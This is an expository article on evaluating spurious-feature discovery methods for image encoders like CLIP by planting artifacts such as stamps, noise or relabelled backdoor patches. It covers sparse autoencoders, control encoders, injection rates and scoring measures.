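# Testing the discovery of unknown spurious features in image encoders with planted artifacts

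## Why spurious features are planted on purpose

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs use in place of the pixels. Images with similar content should get similar embeddings, so the same encoder can serve a classifier, an image search engine or a chatbot that accepts photographs. Embeddings can also depend on things irrelevant to those uses, such as a watermark, a coloured patch or the usual background of some animal. Several methods are designed to find such dependencies without a list of candidates. These methods are hard to evaluate because nobody knows all the dependencies an encoder has. Some researchers therefore add an artifact to the training data and check whether a method finds it.

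Much of this work uses the image half of CLIP, a model from OpenAI whose name stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Two networks learn together, one for images and one for texts, and both produce vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, $s_{ij} = e^{t}\cos(I_i, T_j)$, where $I_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $T_j$ is the embedding of text $j$, and $t$ sets a scale that training also adjusts. The loss for image $i$ is

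$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

which is small only if the image lies much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The same loss applies to each caption against all the images, and the total is the average of the two. With the batch size that Radford and colleagues used, 32,768, each step sets 32,768 true pairs against more than a billion false ones.

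The network trains without class labels. After training, a user can classify an image by embedding the names of the candidate classes as text and picking the one closest to the image, which needs no further training ("zero-shot" classification), or by fitting a small classifier to the embeddings of some labelled images.

### Spurious features without class labels

For a classifier that learns from labels, a spurious feature is an image property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the task is about. CLIP learns from captions instead, and captions can repeat words that appear in the image. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web images that other groups have used to train open versions of CLIP. About 1.08 billion of the images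 contained text, and for 664 million of those the caption repeated at least one of the words. An encoder can therefore match many images to their captions by reading the text, whatever else the images show. When Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on subsets rich in such captions, the models became good at spotting text and lost most of their zero-shot ability on other tasks.

Printed text is informative for matching images to captions, but it becomes spurious when somebody uses the embedding for a task where the words are irrelevant. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, fitted a classifier for eight kinds of truck to CLIP's embeddings and reached 85.0% accuracy. The similarity between two photographs of garbage trucks rested partly on a textual logo in the corner, and when the researchers inserted a logo into every image, accuracy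 fell to 80.5%. An encoder's feature can thus be spurious because it tracks the captions without being what they describe, or because it is used in a later task, which may not exist yet when someone inspects the encoder.

### Representing an artifact and relying on it

An encoder may also carry information it has no use for. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) took photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the encoder's internal vector, to identify the printed word. In the final layer, the probe was right more than 99% of the time for every model they tested. The encoders had learned to read from their original training data, and their vectors included the word even though, by design, it didn't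 help identify the object.

This is enough for the encoder to represent the word in the least restrictive of the senses that *Use and usability* (2026) sets out, in which an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, even if that information never affects behaviour. The claim that the encoder also relies on the word needs a different test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

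CLIP does rely on printed words by this standard. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) show a photograph of a cat that CLIP labels a goose when the word "Goose" is written across it. Hufe and colleagues set to zero the output of a small group of CLIP's attention heads (components that move information from one part of the image to another), at most about a tenth of the heads in a model. Accuracy on images with misleading words rose by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on unaltered images dropped by less than 1%.

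A model can represent a feature without using it in its predictions, and listing what an embedding contains gives direct evidence only of representation. Suppose a watermark appears on photographs at random, regardless of what they show. The embedding may well encode it, and a method could then correctly report that some unit responds to watermarks. But calling the watermark a spurious feature of the model would be a false alarm, because no prediction depends on it.

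### Sparse autoencoders and neuron descriptions

Many of the searches begin by decomposing the embedding. Its individual neurons are poor candidates for inspection because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP and found that the new units were far more specific. An original neuron might fire for both mobile phones and rulers, while a new unit might respond only to one subject, such as parrots.

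A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a few active units. It has an encoder of its own, which is separate from the image encoder, and a decoder. For an embedding $v$ they compute

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are matrices and $b$ is a vector, all three learned. The vector $z$ usually has many more entries than $v$. Training minimises

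$$\lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ produces more zeros but a worse reconstruction. The TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries for each embedding. Pach and colleagues used a version of it with $K = 20$.

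Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is its direction in embedding space. Together the columns form a sparse dictionary, so every embedding is approximately a sum of a few of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on CLIP's vectors for small image patches. One latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina.

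Researchers can also use a latent to test whether a classifier relies on it. Stevens and colleagues changed the latent's value, ran the decoder, added back the part of the original vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and passed the result to the classifier. If the prediction changes, it depended on that latent. When they did this with latents for bird markings, the predicted species changed.

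In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review large evaluations on language models in which SAEs lost to baselines as simple as logistic regression. In those evaluations, researchers had named the concept beforehand and used the method to detect it or act on it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to cases where nobody can name the concept, because logistic regression requires a concept chosen in advance, while an SAE produces a list of candidates without one. This is a reason to try SAEs when searching for an unsuspected spurious feature, but a long list of candidates may still lack the one that matters.

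The candidates also have no names. To get a neuron description, a short phrase for what a neuron or latent responds to, researchers collect the images that activate the unit most and have a model describe what they share. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced an early system for this, MILAN. It took the 15 images that most activated a neuron, marked the regions $E$ where the neuron fired, and searched for the phrase $d$ that maximized $\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$. Here $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions as $d$, and the subtracted term penalizes phrases that people would use for almost any neuron.

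General-purpose multimodal models now describe what SAE latents respond to. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) shows the five images that activate a latent most strongly next to a model's description, such as "wedding dress bodice and upper skirt". Because a fluent description can still be wrong, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues score descriptions in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They give a language model the description and captions of image patches, have it predict how strongly the latent responds to each patch, and correlate its predictions with the real activations. The resulting scores did not correlate with the standard quality measures for SAEs, which also did not correlate with one another. Chiaburu and colleagues take this as support for testing explanation methods against a known ground truth.

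### Hits, misses and planted artifacts

When a method reports that a model with no planted features relies on a spurious feature, researchers can check whether the report is true. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an agent, built from a multimodal language model, that proposes what a vision model depends on and then runs experiments to test the proposal. It found that CLIP recognises teachers by their classroom backgrounds. Researchers can check this by generating pictures of teachers in classrooms and elsewhere and comparing CLIP's scores, which is roughly how the agent checks its own conclusions.

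Checking the features that an agent reports doesn't reveal the ones it missed. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about blindspots, which are groups of images with something in common on which a classifier does much worse than it does elsewhere. Earlier evaluations compared a method's output with a list of known blindspots, which is usually incomplete. Completing the list would require testing the classifier on every meaningful subset of the data, which nobody can do for real photographs. Without the full list, it's impossible to calculate what share of the blindspots a method finds, and a reported blindspot that isn't on the list might be a mistake or a discovery.

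A planted artifact is a spurious feature that experimenters put into the training data on purpose, so they know its form, its location and how often it occurs. Natural spurious features are already in the data when it is collected. If the model has come to rely on a planted artifact and the discovery method doesn't report it, experimenters know the method missed it, and they can count such misses over many plantings.

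Planting helps less with measuring false alarms. Real photographs keep their natural spurious features when a red square is added, so a method that reports something other than the square may be correct. Plumb and colleagues avoided this problem by generating images from a fixed set of simple shapes, colours and textures. This gave them a complete list of blindspots, but the images were very unlike photographs. Li and colleagues instead built 130 object recognisers with 18 kinds of known dependency, such as a bird detector whose score drops when the bird is not on a beach. A second detector creates this dependency by adjusting the first detector's score. This can test a method that works from images and scores, but it leaves no learned trace of the artifact inside an encoder for an SAE to find.

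Recovering a planted artifact has three stages, and a search can fail at any of them. Isolation means that some unit responds to the artifact. Surfacing means that the search ranks this unit high enough for someone to examine it. Otherwise the unit may go unnoticed in an SAE with 24,576 latents, because nobody looks through them all. Naming means that the unit's description identifies the artifact. If every training image with a red square also shows a bird, the images that activate the unit most may all show birds, and the description may be "birds".

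The full test is a blind search, in which the method uses no information about the planted artifact and the person reading its output doesn't know what was planted. Someone who knows about the square can find the right latent in minutes by comparing activations on images with and without the square. That comparison can show that the latent isolates the square, but it doesn't show whether a blind search would have found the latent or identified what it represents.

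## Planting an artifact and checking that the encoder learned it

Missing a planted artifact counts against a search method only if the encoder learned the artifact. The encoder may not learn it if the artifact is too rare or too faint, or if the real content of the images is enough to solve the task easily. Experimenters therefore have to decide what to add, where, how often and at what stage of training, and then test whether the addition changed the model.

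### What to add and where to put it

Many planted artifacts imitate something that gets into real data by accident. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, printed timestamps on ImageNet photographs, as some digital cameras do. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, put a black circular border around photographs of skin lesions, like the edge of the view through a microscope. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used patches of various colours, shapes and textures, with squares 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. They write the operation as

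$$x' = (1 - M)\odot x + M \odot \Delta$$

where $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ is the pattern, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $M$ is a mask with the value 1 where the pattern replaces the image and 0 elsewhere. Values in between make the stamp translucent.

A mask marks the artifact's pixels, but a heatmap of the model's attention should highlight all of them only if the model uses the whole artifact. Pahde and colleagues found that their models responded to the rim of the black circle but not to the rest of it, so heatmaps that accurately showed what the models used overlapped poorly with the mask.

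Other artifacts change the whole image. Experimenters tint or brighten an image by shifting every pixel value. Dreyer and colleagues brightened X-rays of hands by replacing each value $v$, on a scale from 0 to 255, with $0.7v + 76.5$. Blur removes fine detail, and a faint grating adds a regular ripple at one spatial frequency. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, filtered a narrow band of frequencies out of retinal scans to imitate a scanner fault, which is roughly the reverse of adding a grating.

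A nearly invisible artifact can still affect a network's predictions. Dreyer and colleagues hid a text message in the lowest two or three bits of each pixel value in skin-lesion photographs, which changes a value by at most 7 out of 255. One network's accuracy was 76.2% on clean photographs and 34.9% when every photograph carried the message. An artifact like this would be a hard test for naming, because a person looking at the images that most activate the relevant unit would not see what the images have in common.

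Another way to plant an artifact is to swap the background. Waterbirds, a widely used test collection, was made by pasting most waterbirds onto water backgrounds and most landbirds onto land backgrounds. The background is a planted artifact, but it is also a real scene with many features, so a method could report waves, sand or sky and be partly right.

For a stamp or patch, experimenters also choose between a fixed and a random position. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) added small squares to chest X-rays, mostly to those showing a collapsed lung. In one setting, the trained network recognised 97% of the collapsed lungs when the square was in its usual place and 24% when there was no square. When the square's position varied from image to image, the network recognised 93% with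 the square and 50% without it. This suggests that the network relied less on the moving square, perhaps because it was harder to learn.

Position also matters because many training programs apply augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images. Cropping can cut off a stamp in the corner, so a smaller share of the training images may contain the stamp than experimenters report. For this reason, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, added their stamps after augmentation.

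### The stage at which the artifact enters

Planting an artifact during pretraining is the most direct test of how an encoder acquires a spurious feature, because the experimenters control everything the encoder has seen, but it is also the most expensive. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) did not plant an artifact, but it shows that the necessary steps are feasible. It trained CLIP models on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned images, and fitted SAEs to their embeddings. When the CLIP models were trained on a smaller collection, ImageNet-Captions, the SAE features were hard to interpret. Using a smaller collection to save money can therefore make the search for the artifact fail for reasons unrelated to the artifact.

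In CLIP-style training, an artifact on the image is useful only if it helps to pick out the right caption. Bleeker and colleagues created such a link by printing a number on each image and adding the same number to its captions. They then trained a small image-caption model, VSE++, from scratch on this data. When every image had its own number, the model matched images to captions perfectly with the numbers present but scored zero once they were removed, so it had learned nothing else. Numbers that appeared only on the images or only in the captions had little or no effect.

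Bleeker and colleagues could also adjust how useful the number was by changing how many bits it had. With $n$ bits there are about $2^n$ numbers, so in a batch of $N$ pairs roughly $N/2^n$ pairs share each one. In a batch of 1,024, for example, a five-bit number would narrow the possible captions for an image to about 32, and the model would have to tell those apart by their content. Models trained with more bits did worse once the numbers were removed. Putting the same number on every image had no effect on CLIP, since it could not distinguish one pair from another. To plant an ordinary spurious feature, experimenters could instead stamp only images whose captions mention, say, a dog, so that the stamp helps to predict that one word.

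Fine-tuning, which continues a trained encoder's training on new data, takes less compute and is more common. Bleeker and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the images with unique numbers and got the same perfect matching. Without the numbers, CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning, so the artifact had displaced existing abilities. Planting at this stage can show whether a search finds a recently acquired dependency, but it can't show that the encoder would have picked up the same dependency in pretraining, where the artifact would have competed with everything else in hundreds of millions of images. The search may also find dependencies that predate the planting.

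A third possibility is to freeze the encoder and train only a classifier on its embeddings of stamped images. The encoder still gives each image the same embedding, so any new reliance on the artifact is in the classifier. If the classifier comes to rely on the artifact, the embedding must have contained information about it, but the experiment does not show how encoders learn spurious features. It suits the narrower practical question of whether a search can reveal that a classifier uses a feature the encoder happened to supply. In the recognisers that Li and colleagues built, the dependence is even further removed from the encoder because it comes from a second detector.

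Finally, experimenters can leave every model unchanged and add the artifact only to the images used for the search, such as an SAE's training images. This can show that the encoder already represents the artifact and that the SAE has a latent for it. But no model has learned to rely on the artifact, so reporting it as a spurious feature would be a false positive.

### Three meanings of "injection rate"

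Reports of planting experiments usually give a percentage for how often the artifact appears, called the injection rate, poisoning rate or prevalence. This percentage can measure any of three quantities, depending on the report.

The within-class rate $q$ is the share of one class's training images that carry the artifact. Pahde and colleagues report $q$. They put the black circle on 20% of the melanoma images and a timestamp on 10% of the images of diseased digestive tracts. The overall frequency $p$ is the share of all training images that carry the artifact. If the class makes up a share $c$ of the data and no other class has the artifact, then $p = cq$.

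The third quantity is the correlation between the artifact and the label. Let $A$ be 1 for images with the artifact and 0 for the rest, and let $Y$ be 1 for images in the class and 0 for the rest. Every image with the artifact is in the class, so the covariance of $A$ and $Y$ is $cq - cq \cdot c = cq(1-c)$. Their variances are $cq(1-cq)$ and $c(1-c)$. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

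$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-c)}{1-cq}}$$

Suppose that half of one class carries the artifact, so $q = 0.5$. The other two quantities then depend on the number of classes.

| Balanced classes | Within-class rate $q$ | Overall frequency $p$ | Correlation with label | Stamped images per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.63 | about 167,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1/2,000 | 0.71 | 500 |

Going from three classes to 1,000 makes the artifact 333 times rarer but slightly increases its correlation with the label, which approaches $\sqrt{q}$ as $c$ gets smaller. An injection rate of 50% would accurately describe both experiments. But an SAE trains without labels, and if it trains on the same images, the artifact appears in its training data at the overall frequency $p$, which may affect whether the artifact gets a latent at all.

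The formula changes if other classes carry the artifact too. If it appears at rate $r$ outside the class, the overall frequency is $p = cq + (1-c)r$ and the correlation is

$$\rho = (q - r)\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{p(1-p)}}$$

Müller and Berens used two classes of equal size, in which 95% of the diseased retinal scans and 5% of the healthy ones had the filter. Here $p$ is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.90. The correlation would have been 0.95 if they had filtered 95% of the diseased scans and no healthy ones. They describe their data by a different number, the share of filtered scans that show the disease. This share equals $q$ in their balanced design, but it is always 100% for an artifact confined to one class, however rare the artifact is.

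When a dataset has many classes, an artifact planted in only one of them can be too rare overall for a model to learn it well. Dreyer and colleagues put a timestamp on half of the photographs of tench, a fish that is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To make the models more sensitive to the timestamp, they also stamped 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled them "tench". The stamped tench photographs made up only about 0.05% of the data, so roughly two thirds of the stamped images did not show tench. About three quarters of the images labelled "tench" carried the stamp, rather than the half that the stated rate suggests.

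Changing the labels of stamped images makes the model much more likely to learn the artifact. A model can recognize a stamped photograph of a tench from the fish and ignore the stamp, but when a stamped photograph of a tractor is labeled "tench", the stamp is the only clue to that label. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and Lin, Lee and Celik used it to build 36 models in which they could be confident that the patch caused the prediction. The test is somewhat less realistic, since natural spurious features usually come with correct labels.

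### Checking that the model relies on the artifact

When the labels are correct, experimenters have to check whether the model relies on the artifact, and ordinary test accuracy can't show this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that validation and test images often have the same spurious correlations as the training images. A model that uses the artifact therefore keeps scoring well.

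The basic check compares accuracy on clean test images with accuracy on the same images after adding the artifact to all of them. Pahde and colleagues did this for three kinds of network on three medical image collections. One network classified 87% of the clean skin-lesion photographs correctly, but only 28% once they all had the black circle. The share of non-melanoma lesions that it classified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. This rise is more informative than the fall in accuracy, which could have happened only because the circle hid part of the lesion. It shows that the errors went to melanoma, the class that had the circle in training.

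Accuracy can also hide a model's reliance on an artifact. Pahde and colleagues planted a second of static in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for one of 23 conditions. Adding the static to every test recording lowered accuracy only from 96% to 94%, because the score averages over many conditions. For the affected condition, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 43%.

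If every test image has the artifact, some will belong to the class it is associated with, and the model will look better than it is because the artifact points to the right answer on those images. A stricter test uses images on which the artifact points to the wrong class. Müller and Berens compared three test sets: the original scans without the filter, a balanced set in which the filter was unrelated to the disease, and a reversed set in which it mostly appeared on healthy scans. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random diseased scan a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. The ordinary model scored 99%, 92% and 74% respectively, so the effect would have looked modest without the reversed set.

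Their study also includes a model that represents an artifact much more than it relies on it. They divided the embedding into one part for the disease and one for the filter. For the ordinary model, a simple classifier using only the disease part was right about whether the filter was present 84% of the time. They then trained another model on data in which they repeated rare combinations, such as healthy scans with the filter, to weaken the correlation. This model scored 90% on the reversed test set, compared with 74% for the ordinary model, though both scores varied widely between training runs. Yet the simple classifier was still right about the filter 80% of the time.

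### The control encoder

An encoder trained on a planted artifact may respond to it for reasons unrelated to the planting, especially if the encoder was pretrained and the artifact is printed text. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports SAE latents in an ordinary CLIP model, with no planted artifacts, that respond to images with words written on them, and others that respond to land or water backgrounds. If experimenters fine-tune CLIP on images with a text stamp and then find a latent for text, the latent may have been there before the fine-tuning.

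A control encoder should have the same architecture, starting point and training as the planted one, except that the artifact is absent from its data or unrelated to the label. An arbitrary encoder isn't a sufficient control, because it may differ in how well it recognizes text. Lin and colleagues rendered words on blank backgrounds and measured how closely the embeddings of these images matched the embeddings of the words. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, did clearly better than OpenAI's original, and all the models did better on longer words.

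If the control encoder never saw the artifact, a latent that exists only in the planted encoder might reflect familiarity alone. A control encoder that saw the artifact equally often but at random is just as familiar with it, so the two encoders differ only in whether the artifact was useful. Bleeker and colleagues had both kinds of control: a model trained without numbers, and models trained with numbers on the images or in the captions but not both.

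Experimenters then test both encoders on both clean and stamped images, which gives four scores. The drop from clean to stamped images in the control encoder shows how much harm the artifact does by itself, by covering something important or by resembling something the encoder already knew. Subtracting it from the drop in the planted encoder gives an estimate of what the planting added:

$$D = (a_{\text{planted, clean}} - a_{\text{planted, stamped}}) - (a_{\text{control, clean}} - a_{\text{control, stamped}})$$

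Many experiments leave out one of the four scores. For example, Pahde and colleagues also trained models on the original medical images, but they report those models' accuracy only on clean images. We therefore can't tell whether brightening an X-ray would have pushed an ordinary model towards the same diagnosis as a model trained with the planted artifact. Such an effect seems unlikely to explain the result for one of the planted models, whose false positive rate rose from 12% to 97%.

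### A full protocol on medical images

Boland and colleagues report all four scores. They were testing a way to prevent reliance on artifacts, so they needed models that consistently relied on them. They used two datasets, one with 2,914 chest X-rays for training, half with a collapsed lung, and one with 1,120 photographs of skin lesions, half malignant. To each they added one of three artifacts: random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. In training, the artifact went with one of the classes at rates from 75% to 100%, but in the validation and test sets it was equally common in both classes. For each artifact, they trained a network on the planted data and compared it with a control trained on the original images, repeating everything five times with different splits of the training data.

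The following scores are AUROC values for chest X-rays, with the artifact perfectly correlated with the disease in training. AUROC ranges from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Artifact | Control, clean | Control, stamped | Planted, clean | Planted, stamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.491 | 0.489 |
| Fixed square | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.599 | 0.533 |
| Moving square | 0.754 | 0.752 | 0.704 | 0.554 |

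The squares don't lower the control network's score, so the planted networks' drops of 0.066 and 0.150 are due to planting. Noise does lower the control's score, perhaps because it destroys useful texture. The network with planted noise had learned only the noise. It could only guess on clean images, and it did no better on stamped images because the noise no longer predicted the disease. Its score therefore hardly changes between the two, and $D$ is slightly negative, which wrongly suggests that planting made the network more robust. The simple difference works only if the planted network has kept some ability to do the real task.

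Scoring the diseased X-rays with and without noise separately clearly shows the planted network's dependence on noise. It recognised every collapsed lung when the X-ray had noise and none when it didn't. The control network recognised 94% with noise and 81% without.

The control is even more important for the skin lesions. The control network recognised 86% of malignant lesions in clean photographs and 45% in noisy ones, a gap of 41 points without any planting. Planting noise at the 75% rate reversed the direction of the gap, and the network trained this way recognised 67% of malignant lesions without noise and 92% with it, a difference of 25 points. Boland and colleagues report the size of the gap without its sign, and by that measure alone the planted network seems less biased than the control.

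The choice of validation set can also make an encoder rely less on the planted artifact. Boland and colleagues stopped training when the score on the validation images no longer improved. The artifact was useless for prediction in those images, so this rule favoured networks that did not rely on it. They suspect that this is why DenseNet-121, the largest network they tested, showed only weak signs of the artifact in its internal layers. The signs were much stronger when the validation images had the same correlation as the training images. A test of discovery methods needs an encoder that definitely depends on the artifact, so the correlated validation set is the better choice, with balanced and reversed images kept for the final check.

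## Scoring a search that does not know what was planted

Once experimenters have shown that a model relies on a planted artifact, they can run a search method on the model and score the result. The score depends heavily on what information the method or its user already has about the artifact. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) therefore scored known and unknown artifacts separately.

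### Known artifacts, unknown artifacts and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on three tasks: estimating an age group from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis in X-rays of the knee, and distinguishing ten breeds of dog. They planted an artifact in one class of each task. It was either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the artifact, they took images that the model did not assign to the class $j$, added the artifact, and counted how many changed to $j$:

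$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x') = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted class of a clean image and $x'$ is the same image with the artifact. A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three artifacts.

They then tested three types of explanation. Attribution maps are heatmaps of the pixels that most affect a prediction, and they computed these in four ways. Concept activation starts from images the user chose to illustrate a concept, such as the tag. A linear classifier finds the direction in the network's internal vectors that separates these images from others, and the method measures how strongly a class's score changes along that direction. Training-point ranking estimates which training images most affect the model's error on a given test image.

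For the attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The known-artifact measure compares a spurious model's map of a stamped image with the artifact's true location, so a high value is good. The unknown-artifact measure compares a spurious model's map of a clean image with a normal model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because a user who has only clean images would see nothing unusual. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps of a stamped image, and a high value means a user would suspect the normal model as much as the spurious one.

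These are the results for the hand X-rays. Guided Backprop, which passes only positive signals back through the network, has its own columns because its scores differ from those of the other three methods.

| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backprop | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known artifact | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown artifact | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
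| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well in models that relied on it, but they also marked it in models that didn't. For the dog breeds, plain gradient maps matched the tag's location slightly better in normal models (0.76) than in spurious ones (0.71). A user who sees the tag highlighted therefore learns little about whether the model relies on it.

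The blur was harder still, with known-artifact scores between 0.13 and 0.35 across all tasks and methods. The maps therefore hardly marked the blurred area, even when the researchers knew where to look. Another table in their appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same quantity on the hand X-rays, but their conclusions match the lower scores.

The unknown-artifact scores are hard to interpret because Adebayo and colleagues don't report how similar the maps of two normal models are. Maps from any two networks differ to some extent. A score of 0.37 means that the two models' maps of clean images look rather different, which should be a warning by the study's definition, but the difference wouldn't tell the user what was wrong.

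Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur. It produced no false positives on normal models. When they tested only the concepts a radiologist would look at, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. So the method could detect an artifact only if someone already suspected it. They also tried ACE, which proposes its own concepts by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested, and it did not work for stripes or blur.

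Training-point ranking has a similar limitation, because the user has to pick a test image that is stamped. For such an image, more of the top-ranked training images carried the artifact if the model was spurious. A common quality check for this method is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's own class. This share went up in spurious models, which would falsely reassure the user.

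Adebayo and colleagues also ran a blinded study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. For spurious models, the median ratings were:

| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
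|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, people who saw attribution maps or concept scores gave normal models a 4 and spurious models a 3, so these explanations may have made them slightly more doubtful of the spurious models. People who saw training-point rankings gave both kinds of model a 3.

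### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity measures mean little without a baseline. Their heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-artifact measure and 0.996 on the other two. Ideal heatmaps, which marked exactly the right region, scored 1.000 on the known-artifact measure and 0.991 and 0.990 on the others. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated that two random images have a similarity close to zero. The two groups may have scaled their maps differently, which would affect the scores because SSIM depends on the assumed range of pixel values. In any case, each experiment needs its own random baseline.

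Cardozo and colleagues trained a classifier to judge from an explanation alone whether the model behind it relies on a planted artifact. For each artifact, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on these unseen models, so 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, means the classifier found no useful information in the explanations. Noise heatmaps scored 0.51 and ideal heatmaps scored 0.82.

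They then scored real explanation methods on two collections of computer-generated shapes, with a square, a stripe or noise as the artifact:

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the methods beat chance, so explanations can contain information about a model's reliance on an artifact even when people don't notice it. The first study therefore doesn't show that the explanations are empty. But the result doesn't show that a blind search would work, because the classifier had 140 labelled models to learn from, and half of them relied on the artifact it would be tested on. Someone examining a single model for an unknown artifact has no such examples. The classifier also outputs only a yes or a no, which doesn't identify the artifact.

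The classifier may not be detecting the artifact. On clean images from classes that never had the artifact, the ideal heatmaps scored 0.49 because they had nothing to mark. On the same kind of image in 3dshapes, the real heatmaps scored 0.98 to 1.00, so the classifier must have used some other consistent difference between the two groups of models. Training it on models that rely on squares and testing it on models that rely on stripes would show whether that difference is general enough to help with an unknown artifact.

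### Matching latents to the artifact

The unknown-artifact measure assumes that the user has only clean images. Someone searching the training data has an advantage, because it contains the stamped images mixed in with the rest. An SAE trained on embeddings of that data may learn a separate latent for the artifact, and experimenters can check this because they know which images they stamped.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, match latents to concepts that people have labelled, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. They count a latent as firing when its activation is above zero and choose the latent with the highest F1 score:

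$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For a planted artifact, the precision $P$ of the latent is the share of its activating images that carry the artifact, and the recall $R$ is the share of images with the artifact that activate the latent. AUROC is an alternative that uses the strength of the activation. It is the probability that a random image with the artifact activates the latent more strongly than a random image without it.

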